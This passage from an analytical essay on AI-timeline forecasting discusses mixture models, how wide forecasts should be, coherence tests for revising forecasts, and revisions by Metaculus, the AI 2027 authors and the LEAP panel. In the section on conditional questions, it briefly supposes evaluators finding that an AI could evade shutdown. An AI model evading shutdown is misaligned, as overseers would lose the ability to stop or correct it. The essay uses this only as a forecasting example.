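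A forecaster can add the missing evidence afterwards, so "useless" is still too strong. Suppose someone thinks the abilities of current systems are ten times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2040 as if it won't. A prior of 3.7% then becomes 28%, and a prior of 7.7% becomes 45%. The choice of m and what we know about current systems both still make a large difference to the forecast.

The method is also reasonable for estimating the second row of the mixture. If present methods don't suffice, their high scores are weaker evidence of when AGI will arrive, so we lose less by ignoring them. For AGI by the end of 2035, counting calendar years gives 2.4% with m at 300 and 5.1% with m at 100, and counting researchers or computation would raise these figures. The calendar-year figures are well below the 15% to 22% from Lindy's Law, mainly because Lindy's Law, which is the same formula with m = 1,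 includes no initial scepticism.

### Whether the trend already includes new methods

In the mixture, a new approach matters only if present methods fail, but it could also produce AGI sooner than they would. Suppose that if present methods suffice, they have a 70% chance of producing AGI by 2035, and a more efficient approach has an independent 20% chance of doing so by then. The chance that neither does is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%, so the first row rises from 70% to 76%. With w at 0.6, the combined forecast rises from 46% to about 50%.

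A new approach is a realistic possibility. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality public text sometime between 2026 and 2032. A method that learned from much less text, as children do, would remove that limit, though synthetic data might also get around it. Dubach quotes Altman, whose company depends on transformers, betting that someone will find an architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on earlier architectures.

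Forecasters who extend a trend usually allow for some new methods implicitly. Each method may improve quickly and then level off, but if another takes over in time, the overall trend looks smooth. METR's time-horizon trend begins in 2019 and continues through the adoption of training on human feedback and the arrival of reasoning models. Someone who extends this trend and then adds several years for the invention of "the next paradigm" may be counting the same delay twice.

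Alexander expects AI companies to keep scaling language models for as long as that works. If it stops working, he expects them to spend a few months trying ideas they already have, after which progress will resume at the old rate. He thinks a new method would catch up quickly, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and the computing power now exists.

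Past trends support this only for changes no larger than those they contain. METR's trend starts after the invention of the transformer, so it is weak evidence of how long replacing the transformer would take. The study of algorithmic progress by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues covers a longer period and estimated that the transformer was worth about two years of ordinary progress, a good example of a trend absorbing a new architecture. But when expert systems stalled in the late 1980s, deep learning took more than 20 years to replace them. Another wait that long seems unlikely because today's field has far more researchers and computing power, but there is little historical support for "a few months" when the change is that large.

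There are also practical reasons to expect a delay. *From AGI to ASI* points out that people may recognise a new paradigm only once someone has tried it at sufficient scale, which would take a lot of work and money, possibly on hardware and software designed for something else. A reader replying on Astral Codex Ten thinks AGI will need continual learning, meaning that a system keeps learning from experience while it works, and argues that present training methods can't really reproduce this, however much text a model can take in at once. The reader also agrees with Alexander that companies won't put their full effort into finding a replacement until scaling stops producing gains.

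Both sides expect more high scores on familiar benchmarks, so those scores won't settle the matter. Sarma and colleagues suggest testing whether models from training runs that cost $10 billion or more do well on unfamiliar problems, causal reasoning and long, multi-step tasks. The results would be good evidence if someone fixed the tests in advance, so that neither side could explain them away.

A better test would follow one disputed ability over several generations of models. For continual learning, researchers could give each model a month of work in an unfamiliar company and score how much it improves. A low score that rises with every generation suggests that continued progress on current approaches is solving the problem, while a score that stays flat as other abilities improve suggests that those approaches are missing something.

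Suppose a forecaster sets w, the probability that present methods suffice, at 0.6. She thinks clear improvement on such a test within two years has an 80% chance if present methods suffice and a 20% chance if they don't. Improvement would raise w to 0.86, and no improvement would lower it to 0.27. If nothing else in the mixture changed, the chance of AGI by 2035 would rise from 46% to 61% with improvement or fall to 26% without it. Few benchmark results could change a careful forecaster's estimate that much.

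### How wide should the forecast be?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that people should stop choosing between short and long timelines and spread their probability widely. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three to 100 years ahead. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the speed of scientific progress.

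One of his reasons is that well-informed people still disagree. A forecaster who gives a narrow range must assume that those who disagree are almost certainly wrong, but when two equally capable people disagree, each should expect the other to be right about half the time. Another reason is that even people famous for short timelines give wide ranges. Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually every cognitive task, but he gave only a 27% chance that this would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050.

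The mixture table shows why such forecasts have similar shapes. If present methods suffice, AGI will probably come fairly soon, which produces an early peak. If they don't, it could come at almost any time, which produces a long tail. With w at 0.6, the median in the table is about 2037 and 13% of the probability falls after 2100. Someone could therefore reach a forecast much like Ord's without a special preference for wide ranges.

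Forecasting a single date can also lead to bad plans. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms, which gives 28% for the present term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability.

But forecasters can make their ranges too wide. Experts share much of their information and aren't equally good, so giving them all equal weight can be a way to avoid judging their arguments. Wide ranges also score worse when the evidence favours a particular period. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years. If it arrives by then, someone who said 60% will have a much better Brier score on that question, though if it doesn't, Ord's will be better.

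A wide range doesn't settle what people should do either. Ord told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in August 2026 that he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months, and he stresses that uncertainty is no excuse for carrying on as usual. A reader replying to *Broad Timelines* on LessWrong accepts that forecasts should be wide, but thinks most people should still concentrate on the possibility that AI arrives soon. Ord thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting slower projects. A book, for example, takes about five years to have much influence, so on his forecast it has a 20% chance of coming too late and keeps about 80% of its expected value. For someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of transformative AI within five years, the book keeps only 40%.

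## Do forecasters revise enough, and what helps them do it?

Even a forecaster who gives a wide range has to decide how far to revise it when news arrives. Revising too little may be a sign of clinging to a prior commitment, and revising too much may be a sign of overreacting to headlines. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a revision was too small or too large, because they would first have to agree on how much the news should have changed the forecast. Economists can partly get around this problem by checking whether a series of probabilities could have come from a coherent forecaster, which doesn't require any opinion about the subject.

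### Two tests of a series of forecasts

The drift test applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as an AI system winning an Olympiad gold medal by July 2025. Coherent forecasters can't expect their probability to rise or fall on average. Someone who says 20% today and expects to say 30% next month has a reason to say 30% now. Forecasters may well expect many small falls as uneventful months pass before the deadline, but only if a small chance of a large rise balances them.

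Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, add a test of how much forecasts move. They square each change in the probability and add up the squares. If a coherent forecaster starts at p, the expected total by the time the question resolves is p(1 − p). This is because the changes are uncorrelated, so their squares add up, on average, to the square of the whole journey from p to the outcome. The length of that journey is 1 − p if the event happens and p if it doesn't:

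expected movement = p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

For example, suppose a forecaster's probabilities go from 20% to 30%, 50%, 80% and finally 100%, when the event happens. The changes are 10, 20, 30 and 20 points, and their squares add up to 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.18. The expected total is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. This small excess is not meaningful, because totals vary a lot from question to question (a forecaster who goes from 20% to 10% to 0% has a total of only 0.02) and only the average over many questions is informative.

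One person's series of forecasts can look suspicious if it moves enough. If someone starts at 50% and then swings between 30% and 70% thirteen times, the squared changes add up to more than 2.1, which would happen to a coherent forecaster less than 5% of the time. But no single series can show that someone moved too little, since a long run of tiny steps in one direction is sometimes correct.

The two tests detect different errors. In simulations with 100 series of forecasts, Augenblick and Rabin's movement test detected forecasters who moderately overweighted new evidence 62% of the time, while a simple drift test detected them 3% of the time. When forecasters weighed evidence correctly but started at 60% instead of 50%, the movement test detected the error 6% of the time and the drift test 52%. A mistaken prior commitment is an error of the second kind, so the drift test is better for detecting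 it.

Neither test detects every forecaster who ignores the news. If a forecaster gives each of many events a 20% chance, never revises it, and is right about the frequency, one event in five happens. Resolving an event adds 0.64 to its total if it happens and 0.04 if it doesn't, so the average total is 0.16, as it should be.

### Why a median date can drift

Most published AI timelines are median dates, which need not follow either rule. For example, a forecaster who gives human-level AI the same 3.4% chance of arriving every year always has a median 20 years ahead. Each year that passes without it predictably moves that date a year later. Even counting the 3.4% chance that it arrives and the wait drops from 20 years to zero, the median moves later by about 0.3 years a year on average.

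A date also lacks the fixed range of a probability, whose limits of 0% and 100% restrict how much it should move. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if we don't know how uncertain a forecaster was, any series of expected values, however erratic, could have come from a coherent one. A two-year change is large if the person's forecast covers five years but trivial if it covers fifty.

Forecasters could avoid both problems by publishing their probabilities for a few fixed dates, such as the end of 2030 and the end of 2040, every time they revise. Few do this consistently, so the record of revisions to AI forecasts consists mostly of medians.

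### Metaculus since 2020

For years, Metaculus has asked about two versions of AGI. The "weakly general" version requires a single system that can do several tasks, including passing a type of Turing test and learning an old video game. The other is more demanding and includes robotics.

| Date of reading | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2051 | about 50 years ahead |
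| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Report by The Decoder | January 2026 | not given |
| Apparently before December 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| February 2026 | not given | April 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The comparison with the early 2020 date comes from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and the fall from a median of 50 years comes from 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The April 2033 date is from a copy of the Metaculus page that Longterm Wiki saved on 26 February 2026, and the July 2026 dates are from Metaculus's list of questions.

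The crowd's date for weakly general AI moved more than 20 years earlier in under three years, then moved earlier again. The crowd seems to have revised too little at first. If it had understood in 2020 how much language models would improve with scale, it would not have needed such large revisions later. But this judgment relies on hindsight and covers only one quantity. A surprise as big as the success of language models can lead even careful forecasters to revise many times in the same direction.

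The passage of time alone would have moved the "weakly general" date later in 2025 and 2026, so the move doesn't by itself show that the crowd became more sceptical. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* shows a forecast with a 25% chance by 25 December 2025, a 50% chance by October 2027 and a 75% chance by March 2032. When the December date passed without such a system, the first 25% of the probability was ruled out. Half of the remaining 75% is 37.5%, so the new median would be the date at which the old forecast reached 25% + 37.5% = 62.5%. That date is between August 2029 and January 2030, depending on how the probability was spread between October 2027 and March 2032.

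The crowd's median in July 2026 was August 2028, at least a year earlier than this. Other news therefore seems to have made the forecasters expect faster progress, even though their median moved later. The calculation is rough, because different people may have been forecasting each time and some may not have updated their answers.

### The authors of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts substantially in both directions. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. Sarma and colleagues report that it had moved to about 2030 by late that year and call this a healthy sign. They give the starting point as about 2027, but that was the scenario's date and his most likely year rather than his median, so they overstate the shift of about two years by a year.

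FutureSearch found that many others also pushed their AGI dates later over this period, including Metaculus, Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Only Benjamin Todd brought his forward. These forecasters follow the same news and often one another's forecasts, so their revisions are better evidence of a shared reaction than of independent discoveries.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task moved about a year and a half earlier. In updates later in 2026, the group put a superhuman AI researcher, and then the intelligence explosion, in 2027. We can't add these changes together because the milestones differ, but the overall shift is clearly toward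 earlier dates.

Kokotajlo's move to later dates and back within two years was not necessarily an overreaction, because his forecasts are very wide. One 80% range runs from 2027 to after 2050. If the standard deviation of such a forecast is eight years, its variance is 64, which is also the total squared movement we should expect from a coherent forecast before the question resolves. A move of 1.5 years contributes 2.25 to that total, or 3.5%. Strictly, this calculation applies to an expected date rather than a median.

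The reasons for a revision are therefore more useful than its size. Most of the reasons the group gave were measurements, such as faster growth in METR's time horizon and the annualised revenue of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, which passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Another reason was that researchers they respect at AI companies still expected AI to automate AI research soon. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that if nobody at these companies expected automated coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so it must be slightly more likely given that some do. This is correct, but the effect is small because some company researchers would probably make optimistic predictions whether or not automated coding was that close, which keeps the likelihood ratio close to one.

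### LEAP's repeated question

The Forecasting Research Institute repeated one of LEAP's questions for the first time in the panel's eighth survey, in April and May 2026. Panellists forecast how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies by giving a probability for each level of a scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

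Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose over nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The superforecasters started below the experts and moved about twice as far, which closed about half the gap between them. This would fit superforecasters having underestimated AI and correcting the error, but a single rise isn't enough to show that their forecasts consistently drift upward.

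Individuals moved much more than these averages suggest. About 15% raised their forecast and 11% lowered it by more than one level, so the average squared change was at least 0.26. If a typical panellist's uncertainty had a standard deviation of one level, the expected squared movement over the whole life of the question would be 1. More than a quarter of that movement would then have happened in nine months, with over 14 years to go. People who had seen much the same news also moved in opposite directions. Some of this movement was probably noise from panellists who worked out a new answer without remembering their last one.

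On a narrower question in the same survey, the panel seems to have revised too little. METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling about every seven months, which is close to METR's trend since 2019, the slowest of the three it had published in January. The trend since 2023 would have given nearly six hours, and the trend since 2024 about eleven. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a model with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

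The experts may have expected growth to slow, and METR's trends are for the 50% horizon, which need not grow at the same rate. But the actual value nearly passed their forecast within three weeks, so the forecast was probably too low. So the same panel can revise too readily on a vague question and too slowly on a precise one.

### Practices and their evidence

Forecasting researchers recommend many ways to revise better. The evidence for them is uneven, and the best of it comes from geopolitics.

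| Practice | Where people have tried it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Short training in probability | Geopolitics | Randomised trials show a modest gain |
| Frequent, small updates | Geopolitics | Accurate forecasters do this; part of the evidence is causal |
| Combining forecasts | Geopolitics, and the 2022 tournament, which included AI | Large gain over individuals |
| Registered forecasts with resolution rules | AI and geopolitics | Makes scoring possible; no comparison group in the AI contests |
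| Cruxes and conditional questions | AI risk | Clearer disagreement, little change of mind |
| Scheduled updates and post-mortems | AI | Individual examples only |
| Outside review of models | AI | A few reviews that found large errors |
| Triggers for reassessment | Proposed for AI | None yet |

The evidence for training comes from Tetlock's Good Judgment Project. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) reported that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over four years. The training included looking for base rates and averaging several estimates. For someone who would have scored 0.20, a 10% improvement means a score of 0.18. That is a useful gain from an hour of training, but it would not have corrected the error of the superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal.

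In *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues studied how forecasters in the same project updated their probabilities. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes, while the less accurate ones tended to restate their first answer or make rare, large changes. Much of this is correlation. People who follow the news closely will update more often and may be more accurate for other reasons. But the researchers found that training worked partly by making updates smaller.

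We should be careful about applying this to AI. Small updates suit a steady flow of minor news, which is what geopolitical questions often depend on, but some of the most important evidence about AI has come in large jumps. A forecaster who moved by only two or three points after o3's jump on FrontierMath would have been far too cautious.

Combining forecasts has the strongest support. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. If individual scores followed a bell curve, it would have beaten about 84% of them. The reason is easiest to see with the average forecast:

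average squared error of individuals = squared error of the average forecast + variance of the forecasts

Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which average 0.36, while their average forecast of 50% scores 0.25. If they had said 10%, 20% and 30%, their scores would have averaged 0.65 and their average forecast would have scored 0.64, which is hardly better. Averaging forecasts cancels errors in different directions but can't fix an error that everyone shares. Forecasters who read the same papers and use the same trend lines are likely to share errors, so we should expect averaging to help less on AI benchmarks than on a mixed set of questions.

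### What a written record can correct

Registering a forecast prevents forecasters from misremembering it, though it doesn't by itself make the forecast more accurate. In Ajeya Cotra's review of her 2025 predictions on Planned Obsolescence, for example, her largest error was a revenue forecast of about $17 billion, when the result was about $30.5 billion. At first she thought she had misread the question as asking for the whole year's revenue, which happened to be close to $17 billion. Then she realised that she had multiplied the starting figure by the growth she expected. The first explanation would have let her believe she had understood the companies' growth.

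Her next forecast shows how hard it is to act on a lesson. She predicted $110 billion for December 2026 and described this as roughly a fivefold increase, to match her best estimate of the previous year's growth. But $110 billion is only 3.6 times $30.5 billion, and a fivefold increase would have been about $150 billion. Anyone checking her arithmetic in January could have found the error. OpenAI and Anthropic alone passed $100 billion by July, so $150 billion may turn out to be closer than the figure she gave.

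Post-mortems can also correct overreaction. Cotra had predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a leading mathematics journal in 2026. In the middle of that year, amid reports of AI proving dozens of theorems, she decided that the prediction had clearly failed. When she went back to score it, she found the result more ambiguous because her exact wording required AI to write the paper from scratch, as she explains in a later Planned Obsolescence post.

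The AI Futures Project's plan to revise its forecasts every quarter has a similar benefit, because a schedule makes it harder for the group to publish only when the news is flattering. A schedule also doesn't interfere with testing, because the movement rule still holds if we see a forecaster's probabilities only at certain times, provided that the final outcome is included. Nobody has compared forecasters who keep a schedule with similar ones who don't, so the case for schedules is that they take little effort and make errors easier to find.

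### Deciding in advance what would count

The adversarial collaboration's conditional questions barely changed either side's views on AI risk, but such questions may be more useful for checking whether people later revise their estimates as they said they would. If a sceptic writes down that their estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found that an AI could evade shutdown, anyone can check whether it does after such a finding. Tetlock used a version of this method to measure how much less his hedgehogs revised their estimates than their own earlier answers required.

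Sarma and colleagues want conditional questions for another reason. A government that knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that chance, so they recommend asking how timelines differ under different investments or diplomatic agreements. This is sensible but difficult. When the condition doesn't happen, nobody can score the forecast. Forecasts may also reflect the circumstances that would lead to a policy rather than the policy's effects. For example, a forecaster who thinks alarming progress leads to strict regulation might expect AGI sooner in worlds where governments regulate AI strictly, even without believing that regulation speeds AI up.

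Outside reviews, such as John Crox's audit of Tom Davidson's model and titotal's critique of the model behind *AI 2027*, have found some of the largest errors in AI forecasting. Sarma and colleagues note that single teams or individuals usually build the influential models and that few outsiders have tried to reproduce them. Crox's and titotal's reviews both depended on someone choosing to spend weeks on another person's model, which is an unreliable way to check work that governments read.

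Sarma and colleagues also propose agreeing in advance on triggers for reassessment, but their report, drafted mainly by language models, is inconsistent about how firm these triggers should be. In the summary, they call for explicit, concrete ones. For example, they say planners should revise the assumptions behind long timelines if AI completes several-week software projects by itself or substantially automates more than half of AI research. In a later chapter, they warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" because AI has already passed many striking thresholds without any dramatic change in policy.

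These positions are compatible if a trigger starts a review rather than an automatic response. But someone must be able to tell when the trigger has been met. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and a two-week software project is about 80 hours of work. AI companies own most of the data on how much AI automates AI research. A trigger that depends on either measure could be met without anyone noticing, or lead to a long argument about whether it had been met.

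### Measures that stop working and questions that mislead

A forecaster can't revise well if the evidence stops being informative. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and many later models clustered in the high 80s. Once every good system gets nearly the same score, another good score has a likelihood ratio close to one and should barely change a forecast. They also report that GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option on MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen some of the questions in training.

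How much forecasters should revise after a benchmark result also depends on who controls the benchmark. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who wrote them learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. This was a reason to revise less until someone else had tested the model, though it doesn't show that the score was obtained by cheating.

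Even a carefully registered forecast can become hard to score if the benchmark it relies on reaches its limit. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, and by early March she thought this too low. METR has since reached the limit of what its tasks can measure, so the forecast may never be scored precisely. She also predicted a score of 169 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which can add new benchmarks as models reach the top of old ones. In September Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167, within two points of her forecast with three months left in the year. An index that can add benchmarks gives forecasters a longer series to work with, but its scores don't translate directly into tasks a model can do.

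Wording can be as misleading as a saturated test. One LEAP question describes slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asks what share of the panel will then choose each as the best match. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the result as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After a reader and titotal objected, it changed the wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

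A predicted share can differ greatly from a probability. Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 51% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will vote "rapid", and a 49% chance that nobody will. Her mean forecast of the share is 51%, which matches her probability, but her median forecast is 100%. The question didn't specify whether to give the mean or the median.

The reader also objected that the slow scenario was already fast. It included AI that could do about half of eight-hour freelance programming jobs, and robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Anyone who expected less progress had no lower option. One of the report's authors replied that people could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. This defence is fair for a single survey, but when people read the same description so differently,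 a later shift in their answers might reflect a new reading of the scenario rather than a new view of AI.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can affect the event it predicts. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Gordon Moore said it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every chip company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the curve. AI timelines may similarly attract investment, and warnings may bring regulation that slows development.

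This doesn't make forecasting impossible, but it can produce predictable drift. Suppose there would be a 30% chance of automated coding by a certain date if nobody published a forecast, and each 10 points in a widely believed forecast add 2 points by attracting money. A forecaster who announces 30% has made the true figure 36%. If they then announce 36%, it becomes 37.2%. The forecast that stays correct after publication is the value of a that solves:

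a = 0.30 + 0.2a

The correct forecast is 37.5%. A forecaster who keeps forgetting that the forecast affects the outcome will revise upwards each time and fail the drift test, while one who allows for this effect can give the right figure at once. In practice nobody knows the size of the effect, but forecasters can still say whether they have assumed that people will act on the forecast. This matters most for warnings, because a forecast of disaster that leads a government to prevent it will score badly even though it was worth making.

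### Too much revision

Forecasters who try hard to keep up with events often move their forecasts too much, although the usual advice to people who underestimated AI is to update more. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to forecasts of 291 geopolitical events by 3,408 participants in the Good Judgment Project, and found 20% more movement than coherent forecasters would show on average. Random reporting errors would have to be implausibly large to explain this. The habit was also fairly stable. Among people who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second.

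Betting markets overreacted much less. On nearly 300,000 sporting events, prices moved about 5% too much, or about 1% too much once the researchers removed very small trades. The contrast suggests that pooling many people's judgments may cancel some individual overreaction, although betting on sport differs from forecasting geopolitics.

Forecasters can revise too much on average and still revise too little when the evidence is strong. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets.

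Nobody has shown that AI forecasters follow the same pattern, but they may. If a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that present methods suffice for AGI, a new model that does slightly better than the last might have a likelihood ratio of 1.1, which should move the forecaster to about 52%. A result with a likelihood ratio of 10, meaning it is ten times as likely if present methods suffice as if they don't, should move the same forecaster from 50% to 91%. Someone who instead goes to 60% for the new model and 75% for the result has overreacted to the first and underreacted to the second. Writing down the likelihood ratio before choosing the new probability would expose both mistakes, and this would be easy to test on AI questions that resolve within a year.
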